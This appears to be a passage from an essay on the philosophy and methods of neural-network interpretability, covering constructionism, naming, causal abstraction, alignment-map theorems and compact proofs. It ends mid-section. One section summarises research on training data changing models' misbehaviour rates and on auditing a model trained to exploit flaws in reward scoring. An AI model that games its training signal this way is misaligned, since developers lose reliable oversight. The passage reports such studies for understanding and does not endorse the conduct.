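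Latour and Woolgar also considered the reply that a fact must be real if it works outside the laboratory. They answered that they had never seen anyone verify a statement independently of the laboratory's practices. A hospital, for instance, can prove that somatostatin blocks the release of growth hormone only if it sets up the same test. They compared such a fact to a steam engine, which can travel around the world as long as someone lays the rails.

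Claims about networks, however, can sometimes be checked without an interpreter's tools. Wang and colleagues developed their three-step account by patching and ablating, but anyone can check its prediction about extra mentions of Mary by typing in sentences and reading the scores.

### Bicycles, quarks and three points of dispute

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker extended this kind of analysis to technology in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). They use the term "interpretive flexibility" to mean that different groups can understand the same finding or device in different ways. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as a fast machine to show off on, while many women and older riders saw it as dangerous. Some people saw the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, thought it was ugly and unnecessary. After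 riders with air tyres began to win races, most people came to agree that the tyre was a way to go faster, and the argument ended. Pinch and Bijker call this closure.

The example supports the weak thesis. People had disagreed about what the tyre was for and which problem mattered, and they could have settled on a different answer. But nobody's interpretation decided who won the races. Similarly, the heads that lower the correct name's score have the same effect whether they are called interference or a useful brake.

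By the 1990s scholars had described so many things as social constructions that Ian Hacking called his book on the subject *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). He complained that writers often didn't say whether they meant a thing or the idea of it. People clearly constructed the idea of a quark, but that doesn't show that they constructed quarks. He thought scientists and constructionists had three real disagreements, and each has a counterpart in interpretability.

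Hacking's question about contingency is whether a science could have been equally successful without its present ideas. For example, physicists might have developed an equally good physics with no quarks in it. Similarly, researchers who had never thought of sparse dictionaries might have explained language models just as well using parts that don't correspond to features. Nobody has shown whether they could have.

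Nominalism is the view that people divide the world into kinds, rather than finding it already divided. The dispute over whether a network has "One True Decomposition" is a version of the dispute over nominalism.

Realists say scientists go on accepting a result because of the evidence. Constructionists add outside causes, such as careers, funding and equipment already paid for. The term "Name Mover Heads" has probably survived for both kinds of reason, since later experiments agreed with the original ones and later papers and tutorials repeated the name. Researchers could study this directly by checking how often a claim about a network disappears from new papers after it fails a test.

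On a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most constructionist, Hacking scored himself 2 for contingency, 4 for nominalism and 3 for stability. So a person can be a constructionist about categories without being one about everything else. Even someone who scored 5 on all three could accept that patching a certain head lowers Mary's lead, because none of the three positions implies the strong thesis.

### The claim that explanations don't exist until someone explains

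The strong thesis has recent defenders in AI. *Emergent, not Immanent* (2026), by Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji of Sony AI, draws on the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad. In Barad's view, called agential realism, an observer, an instrument and an object don't exist as separate things with definite boundaries before they come together in a particular practice.

Morreale and colleagues use this view to criticise most methods for explaining AI. Some methods treat the tool as a lens that gives a clear view of a meaning already inside the model. Others treat it as a mirror that gives a distorted view of the same thing. Both assume that the meaning was there first. Morreale and colleagues prefer to compare explanation with diffraction, in which waves overlap and produce a pattern of light and dark bands. They express this in symbols:

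δᵢ = D(M, Aᵢ, Hᵢ, Cᵢ)

Δ = Σ δᵢ

E = Ψ(Δ)

Here M is the model, A the tool, H the human and C the context. Each combination produces a partial reading δ, the readings overlap to give a pattern Δ, and a person interprets the pattern to get an explanation E. Different combinations can give different explanations, and none is the correct one. On this view, a network has activations that seem to be about edges to people with certain training and tools, rather than stable "edge detector" units.

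Morreale and colleagues' best evidence is a label that fits badly. Researchers at Anthropic, tracing how one of the company's models produces its answers, grouped several features and labelled the group "Michael Jordan". Morreale and colleagues looked at the text that activated some of these features most strongly, and found Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson and air conditioners. They argue that methods of this kind are built to find properties that people can interpret, even in models that have none.

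This is a fair criticism of the label, but it counts against the strong thesis. The label fits badly because the features respond more strongly to Michael Jackson than to Michael Jordan, and they did so before anyone complained. If the features had no definite pattern of response apart from the practice of labelling them, the label could not be wrong. The case is good evidence that interpreters sometimes accept weak content claims. (An interpreter could answer that a group of imprecise features may still pick out Michael Jordan when they are all active together, which is something an experiment could test.)

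Other parts of the argument also depend on a mechanism that exists before its description. Morreale and colleagues say that simplifying a model to make it readable "erases the original system", but the original model still exists, and anyone with access to it can compare the two. They cite the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi's view that the way machines form abstractions has no common measure with the way people do, so opening the black box might reveal nothing that people can translate. That would be a serious problem for interpreters, but a realist could easily agree, because the claim is that networks have a way of working which people can't grasp. Even in the notation, the tool, the human and the context have subscripts because they vary from one reading to the next, while the model is the same M each time.

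Barad's view grew out of Niels Bohr's work on quantum physics, where a measurement that shows which slit a particle went through also destroys the interference pattern. Recording a network's activations, however, doesn't change the network. Barad meant the view to apply beyond physics, so this difference doesn't refute it, but the example that makes it plausible for particles has no obvious equivalent for networks.

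Many of Morreale and colleagues' recommendations don't depend on the strong thesis. They want interfaces that show several explanations side by side and make clear which tool produced each one. They also think an explanation becomes more credible when different methods repeatedly converge on it, which is close to Wimsatt's criterion. A realist can explain why methods might converge by saying that they all respond to the same network. Morreale and colleagues would presumably reject that explanation, but they don't offer another. They also haven't tested their proposals with users, and their worked example, a tool for interpreting AI-generated music, is imaginary.

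Morreale and colleagues may also exaggerate how many researchers assume that explanations are waiting to be found. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five influential papers by their philosophical assumptions and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Culcu classified three of the five as treating the structures in a network as human constructs, and none as treating them as things that exist independently and are discovered by researchers. Culcu started with 27 papers, cut them to five partly for lack of time, and coded all five alone. None of the five is a study of a particular circuit. Culcu classified one partly from a passage about why people want interpretable models, which has little to do with what networks contain. But Morreale and colleagues also chose their own examples, so neither paper shows what most interpretability researchers believe.

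### Causes outside the model

Someone could know everything about a network's mechanism and still be unable to answer an important question about its output. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, illustrate this with a story from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. The quality of her exam doesn't fully explain her grade, because only one student could have had an A even if several had written exams that good. The explanation has to include the grading rule and the other students.

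Smart and Kasirzadeh call an explanation of this kind socio-structural. Their real example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. An explanation of the model alone would show that past healthcare costs had a large effect on the score, but not why the effect was unfair. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm treated lower spending as a sign of better health.

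"Social" here refers to causes in the world, such as who can afford a doctor, not to the way researchers agree on a description. Smart and Kasirzadeh don't deny that the algorithm has a mechanism. They think some questions require knowledge of both the mechanism and the society that produced its data. Nobody could work out the facts about that society from the weights, however good their tools were.

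The case also shows how a misleading name can lead people to misuse a model's output. The algorithm predicted costs, but people used its output as a measure of medical need. If the column had been headed "expected spending", a doctor might have hesitated to use it to choose the sickest patients.

### Programs that bear the names of hopes

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about this kind of naming in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Programmers label the parts of a program to remember what each part does, but AI researchers were labelling theirs with what they hoped the parts would do. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics". Envisioning's online glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* gives UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as typical examples.

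McDermott complained that these names assume what the researcher is supposed to prove. A reader who sees a procedure called UNDERSTAND in a program will naturally think the program understands something, and the program's author may think so too. He suggested calling the procedure something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Renaming the "Name Mover Heads" to "group A" is the same test.

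McDermott's programmers wrote both the procedure and its name, and could at least say what they had intended the procedure to do, whereas no one designed the heads in GPT-2 small. Today's interpreters usually name a component after looking at what it does, so the name is more like a summary of some results than a hope about what the component will do. But the name can imply much more than the results show, especially when a single word such as "workspace" implies a whole theory of the human mind.

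Neutral names also have drawbacks. A list of 30 components called G0001 to G0030 is hard to remember and doesn't help researchers think of new experiments. "Name mover" is a useful label because the next researcher knows from it to check whether the head moves names. Researchers can use whatever names they like while they are working, and McDermott's rule is best used to check the finished claim.

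Ordinary grammar may cause some of the trouble. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, give the example "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where the verb makes ChatGPT sound like a speaker who means something. They warn that experts make the same mistake when their choice of words implies the understanding that is in dispute. They also recall an experiment by Heider and Simmel, in which people watched a film of moving triangles and circles and described pursuit, fear and escape, though the shapes had no feelings. So even when a description comes easily to almost everyone, that is very weak evidence for a mechanism that matches it.

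### Counting human words in research papers

If names can mislead experts, it is useful to know how often experts use human ones. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured this in a very large number of research abstracts. They adapted a score that Cheng and others had developed, called AnthroScore. A program finds each sentence that mentions a "model", "system" or "network" and hides that word. RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, then estimates how well different pronouns would fit in the gap. The score is

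A = log( [P(he) + P(she)] / P(it) )

Suppose RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 6% and "it" a probability of 2%. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is above zero, so the sentence counts as anthropomorphic, meaning it describes the system in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if it had at least one such sentence.

They applied this to 158,847 computer science papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in 2023 and 2024. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% to 40% over the two years. Among papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. They also examined 41,836 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, a collection of papers on language technology, where the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. In that collection, papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems had among the highest rates,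 and papers on older topics such as syntax had the lowest.

Papers about what goes on inside a model understandably use more human words than papers about syntax. But the score measures whether a pronoun fits, not whether a claim is true. "The model does not understand negation" would probably count as anthropomorphic, although it denies that the model has a human ability. Ibrahim and Cheng found that high scores go with verbs for human actions, but also with verbs that researchers commonly use to write about language models. Some of the increase may therefore come from a change in subject matter. The levels are also hard to interpret, since one collection gives 11% in 2022 and the other gives 34% in January 2023.

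Ibrahim and Cheng care more about the assumptions behind the words than the words themselves, because they think those assumptions affect which experiments people choose. Researchers found that language models solve more problems when prompted to work "step by step", and many described this as reasoning in words, as a person might. Ibrahim and Cheng cite a study in which demonstrations made of random pieces of text helped as much as worked-out reasoning. They also cite a method that lets a model pass its internal activations from one step to the next without turning them into words. Researchers who take "reasoning" literally have little reason to try either experiment. Ibrahim and Cheng don't want to ban human comparisons, which have also led to useful methods, including step-by-step prompting.

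### Whether the wording changes what readers think

Critics often say that words like "thinks" and "hallucinates" give the public a false picture of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, noticed that few people had tested this, and ran an experiment with American adults. They took three published articles about language models and three about recommendation systems, which suggest films and products, and edited excerpts from each set into two versions with the same content. One version of a passage stated that nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

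Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, so that Hou and colleagues could check whether a single reading session can change people's minds at all. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 of the original 900.

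The effect of the wording is the difference between two changes:

effect = (after − before, human wording) − (after − before, neutral wording)

Hou and colleagues assessed each effect with a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if there is an effect divided by their probability if there is none. Unlike the usual significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect.

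When they combined the two technologies, they found evidence against an effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and inconclusive evidence on the last, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. For language models alone, they found weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers, evidence against an effect on seven outcomes and no clear result on five. But the articles about catastrophe had a large effect on some answers. The Bayes factor was 147,324 for a change in people's view of AI's impact on society and about 37 for a change in their confidence in safety testing.

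The human version of the recommendation text described the systems themselves as "strongly influencing" what people buy, while the neutral version described companies as using the systems to influence people. The result is more surprising because this difference changes who is responsible, as well as the tone, yet it didn't appear to affect how much readers blamed developers.

Hou and colleagues are cautious in their conclusions. Eight pages are little compared with years of headlines, and a small effect on each reader could matter if millions of people read the same thing. The participants had presumably heard of AI that "thinks" before the experiment, and half an hour of neutral wording may not undo that. Still, two earlier studies also found that describing AI in such human terms had no overall effect on how people judge AI products. Anyone who claims that the wording alone does serious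 and immediate damage to public opinion now needs better evidence.

The experiment didn't ask readers how they thought the systems worked. Someone could read the human version, come to believe that a language model has thoughts, and still give the same answers about jobs and blame as before. For interpreters, the most important harm is that a word such as "plans" may lead other researchers to accept a claim about an algorithm without evidence. Testing for this would require different questions and participants.

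Text counts and surveys cannot show whether a description of a mechanism is correct. Even if every interpretability paper called attention heads "name movers" and every reader believed it, the heads might still do something else, and papers that used only neutral words could make causal claims that are just as false. Researchers can use these studies to find labels that are spreading faster than the evidence for them, but they have to check those labels by testing the network.

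### Descriptions that become training data

So far it has been safe to assume that a network doesn't change when people describe it. Hacking noticed that human beings, unlike quarks, often do change in response to how they are described. A person with a psychiatric diagnosis may read about it and begin to behave differently, and then psychiatrists have to revise their description of the diagnosis. Hacking called this the looping effect. One of his main examples was multiple personality, a diagnosis whose patients reported more and more separate personalities as books and television programmes about it spread.

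Describing GPT-2 small doesn't change it, just as describing a quark doesn't change the quark, because the model's weights have stayed the same since 2019. But developers train new models on text from the internet, including research papers, news about chatbots and stories about rebellious robots, so what people write about current AI can affect the weights of later models. Unlike Hacking's cases, this loop doesn't require the model to be aware of anything.

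Several experiments suggest that the loop is real, though most of them measured only behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on collections of text that differed in their content about AI. They gave the models written scenarios and recorded how often each model chose a harmful or disobedient action. The model trained on ordinary text did so 45% of the time. Adding many artificial documents in which AI systems behave well reduced the rate to 9%, and adding documents in which they behave badly increased it. Further training as an assistant made the differences smaller but didn't remove them.

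This is good evidence that descriptions of AI can change what a model does, but it doesn't establish what changed inside the model. The model might have acquired a different representation of AI systems that it applies to itself, or it might have learned which kind of answer usually follows a certain kind of story. Both would produce similar scores, and only a test on the model's internals could distinguish them.

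Berglund, Stickland and colleagues also measured behaviour in *Taken out of context* (2023), and got a similar result on a smaller scale. They trained models on descriptions of made-up chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, without giving any examples of its answers. When asked to respond as Pangolin, a model could answer in German, but only if the training data had described the chatbot in many different ways.

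In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internals of a model trained to exploit flaws in the scoring systems that developers use to train chatbots. They first trained the model on documents describing invented flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents. Using a sparse dictionary, they found features connected with the invented flaws that were active when the model exploited them. Unlike most interpreters, they knew which descriptions had gone into the training data, so they could check whether what they found inside the model matched.

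## Mathematical proofs about what a description can show

Unlike Marks and colleagues, most interpreters can only compare a description with the network itself. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when the two match. Roughly, an algorithm describes a network correctly if every change to a step of the algorithm has a counterpart inside the network, and both changes have the same effect on the output. This gives an exact meaning to the claim that a network runs a particular algorithm. Researchers have used the theory to prove that almost every such claim counts as true unless interpreters limit how they match descriptions to networks.

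### Swapping one step of an algorithm

Psychologists sometimes show children or chimpanzees two pairs of pictures and ask whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does, and no if only one does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this task, known as hierarchical equality, as their main example. If x₁ to x₄ stand for the four pictures, one algorithm for the task is:

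B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 (yes) if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0 (no)

This is a causal graph because it states which variables depend on which. Intervening on it means setting one variable by hand and recalculating everything that depends on it.

Geiger and colleagues also give a small network that solves the task when each input is 0 or 1. Its first four units compute

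h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

and its remaining units together compute

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), where p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄

The network answers yes if y is 0 and no if y is larger. (The published version has a plus sign before 0.99, which gives the wrong answer when neither pair matches.)

Suppose an interpreter proposes that h₁ and h₂ together carry B₁, since they are equal exactly when the first pair matches. An interchange intervention, which is a form of patching, tests this:

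1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give B₁ the value it has for the source.
3. Run the network on the base, but give h₁ and h₂ the values they have for the source.
4. Check whether the two answers agree.

| | Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | Source: 0, 1, 1, 1 | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁, B₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | no | no | yes |
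| h₁, h₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| h₃, h₄ | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | no | no | yes |

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such tests in which the answers agree:

IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ network(bᵢ, units from sᵢ) = algorithm(bᵢ, variable from sᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of tests, bᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source in test i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. The toy network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 ways to choose a base and a source. The answers agree in all 256, so the IIA is 100%. If the interpreter had proposed that h₁ alone carries B₁, the answers would agree in only 176 cases, or 69%. If nothing were swapped, the IIA would be 50%.

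*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree under matching interventions even if nothing indicates where the second model stores each variable. Constructive abstraction, a stricter version of the theory, therefore assigns each variable its own group of units, as in the toy example.

### Maps that rearrange the activations

Trained networks are rarely so neatly organized. Working with a different team, Geiger had earlier trained a network on hierarchical equality and could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of units. The team found a match after rotating the space of activations.

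Rotation helps when a network spreads a variable over several units. Suppose a network stores one variable in the sum of units a and b, and another in their difference. Swapping a alone disturbs both variables. An interpreter can instead calculate the sum and the difference, swap only the sum, and solve for the new values of a and b. An alignment map φ extends this to a whole layer. It converts the layer's activations into a list of equal length. The interpreter swaps an entry in that list, and the inverse map φ⁻¹ converts the result back into activations.

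Interpreters usually find the map φ with distributed alignment search, which trains φ until the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's, which are the answers predicted from the description. They then measure how well φ does on new pairs of inputs.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, trace this habit to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces of activation space, such as single directions. Causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and researchers who use more flexible ones can find an algorithm in a network that doesn't seem to contain it.

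Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for hierarchical equality, which has two inner variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but it affects nothing. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in a single step and copies to the output. The circuit never separately computes whether the second pair matches, but an interpreter can still choose a map in which B₁ is D₁, and B₂ is 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal.

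For the base 1, 1, 0, 1, the circuit has D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0, which the map translates as B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. The source 0, 1, 1, 1 supplies B₁ = 0. Both variables are now 0, and translating them back gives D₂ = 1. The circuit then outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts. It passes every other test too, but the comparison of B₁ with B₂ took place in the map.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that this can happen on a much larger scale. According to their theorem, if an alignment map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, given five assumptions:

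- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- Starting from any layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
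- The network gives the right answer for every input.

The theorem covers swaps whose new values come from running the network on some input, which are the swaps interpreters normally make. Its assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training, if one ignores computer rounding. The third can fail in models with large vocabularies, though it usually seems to hold in practice.

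The proof constructs the map in two parts. The first part deals with activations that occur without a swap in that layer. In every entry of the new list, the map gives each input a unique number. This is possible because there are more real numbers than items in any list. Each entry alone then identifies the whole input, so an interpreter can read any of the algorithm's variables from any entry.

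The second part covers the mixtures that a swap creates, in which one entry comes from the source and the others from the base. Since no ordinary run of the network produces such a mixture, the map can translate it back into any activations not already in use. The mixture determines the answer the algorithm would give. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give that answer, and small changes to them don't change the answer, so unused ones are always available. The map sends the mixture to one of these unused activations. Repeating this layer by layer produces an IIA of 100%.

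The finished map is in effect an enormous look-up table that already contains the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples. But the proof does show that a claim that a model implements an algorithm can pass every interchange intervention test and still be uninformative.

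### Networks that have learned nothing

To test whether this problem could affect interpreters in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing flexibility. Their first network had three layers and solved hierarchical equality more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the IIA for B₁ and B₂ fell sharply in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found, which suggested that the network no longer kept the two comparisons in an accessible form. The drop disappeared with a flexible map, so the finding about where the network keeps a variable depended on which maps the researchers allowed. Even when they gave the network random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA above 80%.

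They also tested the Mary and John task on Pythia, a family of open-weight language models, using versions with 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the person giving the drink is the first or second of the two people introduced. The algorithm then outputs the other name. With a flexible map, Pythia models of every size reached an IIA of 100% when their weights were random. The two smallest models fail the task even after full training, but the algorithm could still be matched to them, though less accurately than before training.

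These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A random network has not learned to identify who receives a drink, but its activations still carry the words of the sentence in scrambled form, and changing them changes its output, which is all that a flexible map requires. The map had also learned less than its score suggests. In a separate experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names absent from its training data, and the IIA was low.

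The largest of these models began to solve the task at around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers reached nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even when the model's weights were still random. As training went on, maps with only one or two layers became good enough. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

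This supports the realist. Only the weights changed, while the algorithm, the sentences and the interpreters' vocabulary stayed the same, so the change in how complex a map was needed must be due to the network. If the algorithm existed only in the description, it would be hard to explain why it became easier to find just as the model learned the task. The obvious explanation is that the network was now doing computation that the map previously had to do.

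The finding doesn't show that the network runs this algorithm and no other. Sutter and colleagues report similar patterns for the other algorithms they tried on hierarchical equality, and training may make many kinds of information easier to reach. They say the Pythia results make them lean towards the linear hypothesis, but they can't formally justify this. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

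### Rocks and walls

Philosophers debated the same problem decades earlier. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. For example, suppose a machine goes through states A, B, A, B. A rock observed for four seconds is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its state in each second can be labeled r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If A means "r₁ or r₃" and B means "r₂ or r₄", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. John Searle made a similar argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), suggesting that the molecules in the wall behind him must include some pattern of movement with the same structure as the word processor WordStar. If they were right, we would learn nothing about a brain from being told that it runs a certain program.

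David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that implementing a computation takes more than passing through a matching series of states. The object must also be one that would have moved to the right state if it had started in a different one. If the computation has several variables, each must correspond to a separate part of the object, and those parts must affect one another as the computation requires. Putnam's definitions of A and B describe only what the rock actually did, and they don't divide it into parts.

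Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger argument of Putnam's kind, because it appears to meet Chalmers's conditions. Interchange interventions test what would have happened if a variable had been different, and the alignment map gives each variable its own entry in the translated list. But these entries are parts in a less ordinary sense than I-beams and transistors are, because an entry can depend on every unit in a layer, and changing it can mean rewriting the whole layer. Requiring parts to be groups of actual units would avoid the theorem, but it would also rule out the match that Geiger's earlier team found by rotation. The theorem is also narrower than Putnam's argument, since it doesn't apply to rocks or to networks that get the answers wrong.

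### Reasons for limiting the map

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, every such network implements every algorithm for its task. Even a contrived map gives an interpreter real control, because the swaps produce the predicted answers. But they deny that every match explains something. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by the algorithm above, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should succeed with arrows too, and failure would show that the child was not using the algorithm in its general form.

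By this standard, the results on unfamiliar names count heavily against the flexible maps. Geiger and colleagues also cite some positive evidence from work by Huang and others, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. Geiger and colleagues' claim that flexible maps could not learn the contrived matches is less convincing. The maps failed on only one algorithm, which begins by copying x₁ and whose IIA stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute that failure to a map with too little capacity, so a larger map might succeed.

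Limiting the map makes a claim more independent of its author only if something other than the description being tested justifies the limit. The linear limit partly meets this requirement. A layer typically begins by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding the results, so it can immediately use information that lies along a direction. This is true of the architecture regardless of what a description says about names or drinks.

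However, some networks represent information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that Csordás and others trained to repeat sequences. These networks use a signal's direction to encode each symbol and the signal's size to encode the symbol's position in the sequence. Linear maps miss this arrangement. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find one.

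The linear limit also fails to rule out false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one extra unit, g, that responds to the gender of a sentence's subject but has no connections to later layers. The unit's value is −1 for "The man next to the counter" and +1 for "The woman next to the counter". Another direction, n, controls the verb. Values below 0 give "is" and values above 0 give "are". Both sentences have n = −0.5.

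If an interpreter rotates these two directions by 45 degrees, one entry becomes proportional to g + n and the other to g − n. For the man, the sum is −1.5 and the difference is −0.5. For the woman, the sum is 0.5. Replacing his sum with hers in his sentence and solving for g and n gives g = 0 and n = 0.5, so the model now writes "are". The subject's gender seems to control whether the verb is plural, although g has no effect on anything in the model. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature.

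They prove that linear maps can produce parasite features whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. Rotations can too, under stricter conditions. They then find the nonsensical gender rule in a real Pythia model with about a billion weights, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

Their second case is more worrying, because researchers had proposed it seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, does the same, replacing its carry with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Using the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found a place where such swaps worked. But when they ablated the two dimensions the map had used, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing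 two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Other components might have compensated, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, so this is strong evidence against the match but not proof.

Ablation is useful here because the result doesn't depend on what anyone calls the two dimensions. Testing on new inputs is also useful, although the interpreter has to decide which inputs belong to the same task. Leaving out some names is a fair test of the Mary and John algorithm only because the description implies that the particular names don't matter. The network still determines the result of a test that the description helped to choose.

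None of this identifies a single correct map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can exist even when the network and the algorithm are fixed. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Those who train classifiers to read information from activations argued for years about how complex the classifier should be, and Sutter and colleagues say the question was never settled.

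### Judging a description by the proof it allows

An alignment map can do any amount of computation without affecting the IIA. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proposed a method that counts this computation in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They use a description of a mechanism to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. The description scores well if the proof is short and the guaranteed share is close to the network's true accuracy.

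The toy network for hierarchical equality shows why a good description shortens the proof. Suppose each input can be any whole number from 0 to 9. Without a description, the proof would require running all 10,000 combinations. But h₁ and h₂ affect the answer only through their sum p, which is the gap between the first two numbers, and q plays the same role for the other two. It therefore takes only 300 checks to guarantee 100% accuracy: the 100 possible first pairs, the 100 possible second pairs and the 100 combinations of p and q.

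A false description, such as "the network ignores x₂", wouldn't support this proof, because the checks on the first pair would fail. A contrived alignment map wouldn't help either, because a proof that relied on a look-up table would have to check the table's entries one by one and would be no shorter than one that runs every input.

Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. These models attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can calculate the least attention the largest number could receive and show that the model would still output it, without running the model on every list. The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing a proof, on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful descriptions gave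 tighter guarantees.

The main obstacle was noise. Trained weights contain many small irregularities that no short description covers, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all shift the answer in the wrong direction. The guarantee can then be weak even if the description is right, so failing to find a short proof with a tight guarantee is only weak evidence against a description, though finding one is good evidence for it.

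In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues later used the method to compare competing explanations. They studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the different ways of reordering five objects. Using their own explanation, they proved that 45% of the networks they trained on reorderings of five objects were at least 95% accurate. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from earlier researchers' explanations alone.

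Compact proofs depend unusually little on who writes them, because a computer can check every step and the proof holds whatever the parts are called. But the networks studied are tiny compared with a modern language model, and the guarantee covers only accuracy on a stated set of inputs. Two different descriptions could also give equally short proofs with equally tight bounds, and the method would then give no reason to prefer either.

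## Small networks in which every explanation can be checked

Compact proofs can fail to decide between two explanations, and in a language model nobody can count how many others would do equally well. In a network with only a few units, a computer can test nearly every possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of search in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and almost always found many explanations that passed every test.

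They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests. The term comes from statistics. If you know only that an apple and a pear cost £1 together, the price of the apple isn't identifiable, because 40p and 60p fit as well as 50p and 50p. Two explanations of a network conflict, in this sense, if they describe the same behaviour in the same simplified terms but give different algorithms for it, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

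### Two ways to search a network for XOR

XOR is a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. The researchers then searched it using the two strategies that people use to interpret larger models.

One strategy looks for a circuit first and an algorithm afterwards:

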